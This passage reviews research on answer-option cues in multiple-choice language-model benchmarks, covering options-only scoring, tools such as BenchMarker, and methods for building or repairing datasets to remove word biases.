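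Niven and Kao came closer to showing that a model uses word cues to answer. On ARCT, where a system picks which of two statements links a reason to a claim, the language model BERT scored 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. Given only the two statements, it reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao concluded that cues accounted for the entire 77%.

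That sum is less convincing than it looks because it compares the best runs of models whose scores varied widely from run to run. On average, BERT scored 65.6% with the statements alone, 60.0% with the reason added, and 67.1% with everything. The word "not" cannot explain the result by itself, since it is worth only about 1.5 points in the test set, so BERT must have combined many weaker cues.

Niven and Kao's second experiment is stronger. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Niven and Kao added a copy of the question with the claim reversed, so that Google is a harmful monopoly and the other statement becomes correct. They did this for every question, so each statement was right once and wrong once,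 and any system that used only the statements would score exactly 50%.

On this mirrored test, BERT's best score was 53% and its average was 50%. The new questions require the same kind of reasoning as the old ones, so the drop is good evidence that BERT had depended on cues. It does not show that BERT could not learn to follow arguments, because the original training data was small and rewarded the use of cues.

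### Scores of models that never trained on the benchmark

Researchers now usually test large language models by giving them the questions in a prompt, without training them on the benchmark. These models have had less opportunity to learn the habits of the benchmark's writers, but they can still score above chance when shown only the options.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four openly available models on ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). The models saw only each item's answer options, after 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was Llama 2's 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct continuations and a language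 model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped the models.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) extended this to reading comprehension by removing both the passage and the question. Models consistently scored above the majority baseline on the five benchmarks tested.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, helps it find more clues in the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options of 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with no solved examples. All the models did well above chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On ARC, it raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 46.4% to 52.9%, while the score of Cohere's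 Command R fell from 45.3% to 44.4%. When the models also had the question, reasoning helped in 25 or 27 combinations (the paper gives both numbers). Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's options-only score slightly.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, reached a stronger conclusion from 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including RACE. The weakest reasoning model did better on options alone than the strongest non-reasoning model. But the two groups of models also differ in training and general ability. Switching reasoning on and off within one model, as the 12-model study did, better isolates the effect of reasoning.

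Training changes the picture again. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on options alone and scored it on questions it had not seen:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
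| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A prompted model's options-only score can therefore greatly understate how distinguishable the correct and incorrect options are.

Chandak and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds on the share of questions that a model can answer from the options alone, but the scores include lucky guesses. If a model could answer some MMLU-Pro questions this way and guessed at random on the rest, a score of 41% would mean that it could answer about 34%. On MMLU, a score of 39% would mean that it could answer only about 19%.

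### Elimination, inference and memory

A model that picks the right option without the question may have used a telltale word, ruled out false or implausible options, inferred the likely question, or memorized the item during training. The score is the same in each case, so researchers have tried to test these explanations one at a time.

Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge each option separately or compare them. They showed a model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If the model accepted two options and one was right, it scored half a point, the expected score from guessing between them. If it accepted none, it scored a quarter. On ARC and MMLU, models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together. Part of their skill therefore came from comparing options, such as noticing the one even number among three odd ones. A token test would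 not detect this kind of clue.

On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when given one option at a time than when given all four together. Cues within individual options may be enough to pick the answer there, although the longer texts may also have made the four-option prompt harder to handle.

The same study tested whether models could infer the missing question. Each model wrote a question to fit the options, then answered it. Scores were close to the options-only scores on ARC and MMLU. When the researchers substituted an unrelated question, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the inferred questions carried useful information. For Llama 2 on ARC, the researchers read 50 examples where this method found the right answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the inferred question, and in 18 of those the inferred question had the same meaning as the original.

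For ARC, Balepur and colleagues took 180 texts in which models reasoned from the options alone and sorted them by strategy. In some, the model eliminated options on factual grounds, for example because rabbits don't eat mice. In others, it recalled facts, used patterns among the options or guessed the question. In a few, it used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. The questions that models proposed matched the originals 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

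This makes inference a plausible explanation for many successes, but a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. The researchers checked this in three ways. Adding reasoning usually left the answer unchanged, another model could predict the chosen answer from the reasoning with over 90% accuracy, and the reasoning mentioned planted oddities, such as duplicate options, whenever the model kept its answer. These results make the written reasoning more credible, but a mild preference for a word like "may" could still influence an answer without being mentioned.

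*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* makes a similar argument for reading tests. In its experiments, models discarded wrong options one by one, or invented a passage that would justify an option. Both methods were about as accurate as ordinary options-only prompts, which the paper takes as a sign of genuine reasoning. But two methods can be equally accurate while getting different questions right. In the 2024 study, answering directly and answering through an inferred question had similar accuracies, but the two methods agreed only moderately on which items they got right, averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

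Memorization is the hardest explanation to rule out when models answer correctly from the options alone. The 2024 study gave models the question with the correct answer repeated four times, with four blank options, or with no options, and asked for the letter of the right answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could beat the baseline, and the models did so just once, by a small margin. But these prompts would not detect a model that remembered the *wording* of the correct answer without its letter, and remembering the wording would be enough to choose correctly from the real options.

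The most recent evidence comes from medical exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Each model saw only the answer options of 2,576 questions and tried to reconstruct each question, and another model judged whether the result matched the original. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four. When given the full questions, they still scored well on those they could not reconstruct, so their high scores did not depend on the ones they could.

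Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can reconstruct a question from its options without having memorised it, because four distinctive diagnoses can reveal what the question is about. A model may also fail to reconstruct a question it has seen before. Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they gave models the question without the options. This drop need not mean that the options contained telltale words, since recognising a diagnosis in a list is easier than producing it.

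### BenchMarker's attempt to separate inference from shortcuts

*BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, uses inferred questions to decide whether a test item has a shortcut. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and the toolkit combines their results by majority vote. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right option and the guessed question does not match the original. If it does match, the toolkit treats the success as harmless, because the models have in effect answered the real question.

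On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models chose the right option without seeing the question 83% of the time, but only 6% of the questions counted as having a shortcut under the rule.

That low figure is hard to reconcile with a much simpler test in *Judging by the Cover*. A classifier using six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, separated correct from incorrect TruthfulQA answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier was not given the questions and could not infer them from these features. Without the count of negations, accuracy dropped to 62.5%. TruthfulQA therefore contains a substantial cue that BenchMarker's rule mostly does not flag.

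Suppose one option says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the other says that it does not. Anyone can guess the question from these options. A model could guess it too, yet still choose the second option because true answers in this benchmark often contain "not". If the model's guess matches the real question, this shows that the model could infer the question, but not that it used the inference to choose its answer. Denials are often the right response to misconceptions, but a system that always preferred them would still score too high.

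The rule can also err in the other direction by counting lucky guesses as shortcuts. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least two of them would be right on about 16% of the questions. BenchMarker found shortcuts in 12% of MMLU questions, no more than such guessing could produce. It found them in 31% of HellaSwag questions, which is harder to attribute to luck. The matching step also adds some error. On 271 test items, the GPT-5 judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a judge that never reported a mismatch.

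The rule also needs a different definition of "harmless" for reading comprehension. ARC tests knowledge of science, so a model that infers the question from the options and answers it has shown some of that knowledge. A reading test is supposed to measure whether the model understood a particular passage. A model might guess from four options that a blogger needs help getting dressed and that a disability is the likely reason. That guess is sensible, but the model made it without reading the blog. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on whether the benchmark is meant to measure common sense or reading.

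### Whether models use the options when they also see the question

A model that can answer from the options alone may not rely on them alone when it is given the full item. Chandak and colleagues make this point about their own results. Similarly, a student who can guess well from the options may still read the passage.

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, tried to measure how much the options influence a model's answer when the question is present. They compared the gap in score between the model's two highest-rated options with and without the question. If the options alone accounted for more of the gap than the question did, they called the decision "choice sensitive". For example, if option B leads option C by 3 points with the question and by 2 without it, the options contribute 2 points and the question 1, so the decision is choice sensitive.

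About 20–40% of decisions by open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families met this definition when the prompt listed all the options, and 50–60% did when the model rated each option separately as a continuation of the question. Models trained to follow instructions usually had lower rates than the versions without this training.

Despite these figures, the models might have chosen the same answers without the cues. In the example, B would still beat C by 1 point after subtracting the preference that came from the options. The measure also counts preferences from any source, including knowledge of which statement is true.

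BenchMarker offers some evidence that models don't rely heavily on shortcuts in normal testing. If they did, they should score higher on questions with shortcuts, but ten models given the full questions averaged 73% on those questions and 77% on the rest, with each benchmark weighted equally. Removing the questions with shortcuts also left the ranking of the models unchanged. This evidence is only indirect, because a question that models cannot guess from its options may be unusual or badly worded, and therefore harder for other reasons.

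Raman and colleagues compared models that reasoned with the options in view and models that had to answer without them. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with the options. The researchers call much of this gain "exploitation", but a model can also use the options legitimately, for instance by checking each one in an equation.

To test whether the correct option's presence mattered, researchers replaced one option in each question with a version of "none of the above", which was the right answer in a quarter of the four-option questions. When models saw only the options, the reasoning models' advantage over other models fell from 12.6 to 5.3 points. Part of that drop came from a new bias toward the replacement, which reasoning models chose 56% of the time.

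A more direct test would, like Niven and Kao's, change the cue without changing the task. A researcher could reword a reading benchmark's options so that "may" appeared equally often in right and wrong ones, have people confirm the answers, and compare a model's full-input scores before and after. Nobody appears to have published such a test of 2026 models on the four reading benchmarks.

### What the two tests add to each other

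A token test identifies words for an editor to check, and its counts do not depend on a model's knowledge. An options-only score, however, can rise on an unchanged benchmark simply because a newer model is better at guessing the question from the options.

An options-only score measures the combined effect of all the clues, but a low score suggests that the options don't give away the answer only if the model was capable of learning the task. In Huang and Zhu's experiment, BERT barely beat guessing on RACE even with the full input. Researchers should therefore train the model on the options and also report its score on the complete questions.

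An analyst can connect the two results by splitting the options-only score. For CosmosQA, that means scoring the questions with "None of the above" separately from the 28% without it. If the model did little better than guessing on the second group, the phrase would matter far more than the 3.8 points gained by simple elimination suggest. If the model scored about 57% on both groups, most of its advantage over guessing would have to come from other sources, and editing the phrase would fix little. The analyst should also run the model on the question and options together, since neither a token test nor an options-only score would have shown that a model can answer 86.4% of Possible Stories without the stories.

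## Testing for word cues while a benchmark is being built or repaired

The token test is most useful when a benchmark's builders run it after each batch of new questions, while they can still change how people write the options. Once the benchmark is finished, they can only edit questions, delete them or publish a warning.

### Testing each batch and finding the cause

Suppose a builder collects 10,000 four-option questions in ten batches of 1,000, and the invented word is in 1% of the options. Each batch then has about 40 options with the word. If 14 of them are correct, the share is 35%, but an uninformative word would reach at least that share in about one batch in ten. After each batch, the builder should therefore test all the questions collected so far. Stock phrases can be detected much sooner. At the rates in CosmosQA, "None of the above" would appear about 720 times in the first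 batch and be correct about 65 times, instead of the 180 expected by chance.

Each time a builder retests the growing set of questions, there is another chance of a false alarm. A builder who wants strict control over ten rounds can divide α by both ten and the number of words tested, but limiting the false discovery rate is often enough at this stage.

For each flagged word, the builder breaks the counts down by writer, by version of the instructions and by template. If most of the excess comes from one person, the builder can talk to that writer or limit how many questions each person writes. If a phrase comes from a form or a program, the builder can change how often it appears in right and wrong options. If the excess is spread over many writers, the cause is probably something they all read, such as the instructions.

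Writers readily copy word patterns from the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 crowdsourced benchmarks and found that one dominant word pattern covered about 73% of the examples in the instructions and about 60% of the collected data. In CosmosQA, seven of the eight example questions in the instructions begin with "What" and an auxiliary verb such as "is" or "did", and so do 45% of the training questions. When the researchers collected data for two of the benchmarks without showing any examples, the dominant pattern became much rarer. These patterns are in the questions, so they can't give away the correct option by themselves, but patterns in example options could spread in the same way. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples. Gardner and colleagues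 suggest using pictures instead of text as prompts, or giving writers random words to include.

After changing the cause of the cue, the builder tests the flagged word on new questions only. Because this is a single test of one word, it needs no correction for the rest of the vocabulary. If 50 of the next 200 options containing the word are correct, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 32%, which excludes the old share of 35%. A non-significant result from one batch of 40 would be weak evidence either way.

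Some builders give feedback while people are still writing. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023) describes VAIDA, a system that shows crowdworkers and analysts how strongly a new example contributes to artifacts. In its user study, people learned to recognise and avoid them. But a writer who sees that a word is flagged may switch to a synonym, so the builder still has to test later batches. Fixed rules can catch other faults before the builder counts any words. For *EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark about tool use in videos, a program looks for "all of the above", near-duplicate options and a correct answer that is systematically longer than the others. Failed items go back for rewriting or to a human reviewer.

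### More writers, better feedback and adversarial writing

Hiring more writers reduces the effect of each writer's habits. Gardner and colleagues model this by splitting a dataset into slices, one per writer, each with its own probabilities of discarding examples. If the habits are unrelated and can favour either correct or wrong options, they cancel out as the number of writers grows. Suppose a word's share of correct options varies between writers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around 25%. With 25 equally productive writers, the standard deviation of the average is 2 points. But if the instructions raise everyone's share by 5 points, those 5 points remain however many writers there are. Habits that only ever favour correct options also leave a bias, though averaging makes it smaller.

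Two experiments with multiple-choice reading questions tested other changes to the writing process. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four groups. The first group only wrote questions, and the second also had to explain them. The other two took a tutorial and three practice rounds with feedback, and only the better writers continued. Experts judged the work in one of these two groups, and mostly fellow workers judged it in the other. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, compared ordinary writing with *adversarial* writing, in which workers tried to write questions that a language model would get wrong. Workers had to make three attempts before they could submit a question that the model had answered correctly.

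Both studies trained models on partial input and scored them on questions left out of the training:

| Study and method | Options only | Options and question | Options and passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nangia and colleagues: basic | 34.9% | 41.9% | 69.9% |
| Nangia and colleagues: with explanations | 33.9% | 38.3% | 57.9% |
| Nangia and colleagues: feedback from workers | 35.2% | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Nangia and colleagues: feedback from experts | 35.7% | 42.8% | 52.0% |
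| Sugawara and colleagues: ordinary | 38.6% | 46.0% | 71.6% |
| Sugawara and colleagues: adversarial | 32.7% | 41.5% | 51.9% |

Expert feedback did not change the options-only score, but it cut the score by 18 points when the model saw the options and passage without the question. One likely reason for the drop is that writers in the basic group often copied one or two words from the passage as the answer, which let a model find the right option without the question. Options averaged 3.7 words in that group and 9.1 in the expert group. In both groups, correct options tended to be longer than wrong ones, and a rule based on length alone scored about 34%, almost as much as the trained model. The experts graded clarity, creativity, how much reading a question required and whether the wrong options were tempting, but not length or word choice. Feedback probably has to mention such cues to reduce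 them.

Adversarial writing lowered the options-only score by 6 points. Some of that drop may reflect harder questions, because a model trained on RACE also fell from 91.0% to 76.9% with the full input, on questions whose answers the human checkers agreed on. The method also narrowed the range of questions, as workers learned that the model often got "how many" questions and generic ones such as "which of the following is correct?" wrong. Neither study ran a token test. Such a test would have missed most mild cues, because the first study had only about 1,500 questions per group and the second had 2,170 per method.

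### When small edits remove a bias

Builders can also repair existing examples by changing a few words and labelling the result again. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this removes a word's association with a label, for tasks with two equally common labels. Their answer depends on three quantities:

- *r* is the probability that the original writers discarded an example because it combined the word with the "wrong" label.
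- *e* is the share of the word's appearances in the edited texts that are new, meaning that the original text lacked the word.
- *s*, the *edit sensitivity*, is the share of edited texts containing the word whose label changed.

Suppose 70% of film reviews containing a certain word are positive, and 50% of those without it are. If e is 0.1, then 90% of the edited reviews with the word had it before and 10% did not. The share that were originally positive is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. The editors then change the label in a share s of the cases:

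| Edit sensitivity (s) | Positive share after editing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 41% |
| 1 | 32% |

If "bias" means the distance of the share from one half, the proof comes down to

bias after editing = (1 − e) × (1 − 2s) × bias before editing

The result is zero exactly when there was no bias to begin with (r = 0), the label changes half the time (s = 1/2), or every appearance of the word is new (e = 1). In the first case there is nothing to repair. Meeting the third condition for all words would require editors to replace every word of every text, which would no longer be a small edit. Removing the bias with small edits therefore requires changing the label half the time.

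Always changing the label fails because it reverses the bias. The 68% of reviews that were positive become negative, and the word now marks negative reviews about as strongly as it marked positive ones. Pooling the edited reviews with the originals would bring the positive share back to about 51%. Niven and Kao's mirrored argument questions work this way, because each statement is right once and wrong once in the combined set. But pooling balances only words that stay in the text, and editors usually reverse a review by replacing the words that express the opinion.

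The proposition also assumes that the words, the edits to them and the changes of label are independent of each other, which is never true of real editing. For example, 25 negative reviews might contain "terrible" and stay negative after editing, while an editor makes 25 positive reviews negative by adding "terrible". Half of these 50 reviews changed label, as the proposition requires, but all 50 are now negative. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat their result as a guideline. Editors should change the label about half the time, whichever words they edit, and keep testing the edited data.

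BoolQ has yes/no questions about a paragraph, and many words in the original questions were associated with "yes". In a set of edited questions from earlier work, almost no word was significantly associated with either answer. The median edit sensitivity across words was 0.43, at which the formula leaves at most 14% of a word's bias. The mean was 0.35, which would leave up to 30%. Fewer words also reach significance in a small set of edits because there is less data, so builders should compare words that have similar counts before and after editing.

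Every edit to the IMDb film reviews changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word. The plots of the original and edited reviews showed no apparent difference. This fits the formula, because a roughly symmetric plot looks much the same when every dot moves to the other side of 50%.

### Four questions about the same four options

When questions have four options, the options containing a given word should be correct 25% of the time. Suppose they are correct 35% of the time, and an editor rewrites each passage so that the right answer moves to one of the other three options, chosen at random. Options containing the word would then be correct in (1 − 0.35)/3, or about 22%, of cases, a smaller bias in the opposite direction. To reach 25%, the editor must leave the right answer unchanged a quarter of the time.

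Builders can get exactly 25% without relying on chance by writing four questions about the same options, each with a different answer. For example, a passage about a village in winter could have these options:

- A. The bakery may close.
- B. The bus may be late.
- C. The road is icy.
- D. The shop never opens on Sundays.

The four questions are about what worries the baker's customers (A), why Omar leaves home early (B), why the driver goes slowly (C) and why Omar buys milk on Saturday (D). The table counts option rows, first for all four questions and then without D.

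| Token | Options containing it | Correct rows, four questions | p̂ | Correct rows without question 4 | p̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 3 of 12 | 0.25 |
| may | 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| never | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

A token that appears in m of the options appears in 4m rows, and the option is correct in m of them, so p̂ is always m/4m = 0.25. This holds for any number of passages, and also for phrases and option length. A system that sees only the options and picks the same one each time gets exactly one of the four questions right.

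If checkers reject one of the four questions, the options are no longer balanced, so the builder must replace that question or drop all four. All four must also go into the same part of the benchmark, because a model trained on three of them can work out by elimination which option answers the fourth. The design doesn't remove clues that come from the question and options together, which let a model answer most of the questions in Possible Stories without the stories.

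### Why deleting questions flatters the result

The builder could instead delete 53 of the 140 questions whose correct option contains the invented word. That leaves 87 correct options out of 347 with the word, a share of 25.1% and a z of 0.03. Choosing options with the word would no longer help anyone answer these questions, but the new z is not evidence that the benchmark is clean, because the builder chose the deletions to produce it. The writers still have the habit, and 35% of the next options they write with the word would be correct. The deletions also remove 159 wrong options, which changes the counts of all the words in them.

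A filtered benchmark can pass one check and fail another. Prompted models score lower from the options alone on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options scored even higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag.

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues used the z-statistic to filter training data. Their program adds examples in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z-statistics for each label among the examples accepted so far, then rejects new examples that pair one of those features with that label. When a language model trained on SNLI wrote the examples, the filter rejected about 85% of them. The researchers then retrained the model to avoid the flagged patterns.

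A model trained on the filtered and newly generated examples scored 82.8% on a hard subset of SNLI's test questions, compared with 80.3% after training on the original data. On the ordinary test questions, where cues still help, the new training data lowered the score from 90.5% to 88.1%.

*FinNLI* (2025) applied the same filter to machine-written sentence pairs about finance. The z linking "might" to merely possible statements dropped from 56.75 to 25.82, still far above any threshold. Because z grows with the square root of the number of examples, randomly discarding 79% of the examples with "might" would have lowered it just as much. Builders should therefore report the word's share and count as well as its z.

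Gardner and colleagues also controlled for size by comparing the "ambiguous" SNLI examples, on which a model's predictions vary, with a random sample of equal size. The ambiguous examples had fewer significant words, and the drop included mild associations as well as extreme ones. This is better evidence than retesting after deletion, because nobody had used word counts to choose the examples. The evidence isn't fully independent, since a model that has learned a word cue tends to be consistently right where the cue works, and those examples don't count as ambiguous. Gardner and colleagues also dislike discarding whole examples because of one word. For a word like "nobody", which is almost always in false sentences, filtering could remove nearly every example that contains it.

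Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, used filters based on answer statistics to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, which asks about distances and positions in videos. A model trained on separate questions from the same templates then scored 32.0% without the video, down from 44.7%, and 48.7% with it, down from 57.1%. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. They used the same kind of control, removing as many questions at random, which left the gap at 12.4 points. They also recommend testing the benchmark again after each round of deletions, because removing some questions can make others predictable.

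### Options that a machine writes or repairs

Language models can write wrong options cheaply, but Zotos and colleagues found that wrong options from different models resembled one another more than they resembled human-written ones. If a person writes the right answer and a model writes the rest, style alone may give away the answer. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) describes a more obvious cue in machine-written questions for a data science course, in which sometimes every wrong option contained a negation and the correct one did not.

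The best-known case is MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring each question from four options to ten. After allowing for lucky guesses, Chandak and colleagues' trained model could answer far more of MMLU-Pro than of MMLU from the options alone. The benchmarks' questions also differ, so the new options may not explain the whole difference. Having a language model write both the questions and all the options does not solve the problem either. On a version of MMLU made this way, the trained model scored 61%, compared with 39% on the original.

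In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found shortcuts in 12% of questions in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The equal rates don't show that the options added in MMLU-Pro were harmless, because lucky guesses could account for the whole MMLU figure but would produce only about 3% in MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. From MMLU to MMLU-Pro, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question, the answer is "zero" and a machine-written wrong option is "does not change".

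The most direct measurements of machine repair come from medical questions about images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, had GPT-5.4 make small edits that removed one kind of cue from the options without changing the right answer. They then compared the accuracy of 17 model configurations before and after:

| Cue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option longer or more specific than the rest | 306 | −6.58 |
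| "Always", "never", "only" and similar wording in wrong options | 101 | −3.50 |
| Only the correct option names a place, direction or range | 101 | −4.77 |

After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong ones 2.9 points less often. The edits therefore drew models towards the edited options instead of just making the questions harder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may also have made a wrong option more plausible, which would lower accuracy even if no model used the cue.

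They also selected 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models scored 12.3% from the options alone and 5.2% from the question and options without the image. The second score is far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the selection most likely favoured questions that models of this kind get wrong. A different model might do considerably better.

Asking a model to fix every error at once works less well. Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA and gave them a list of the writing errors in each question. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a new error.
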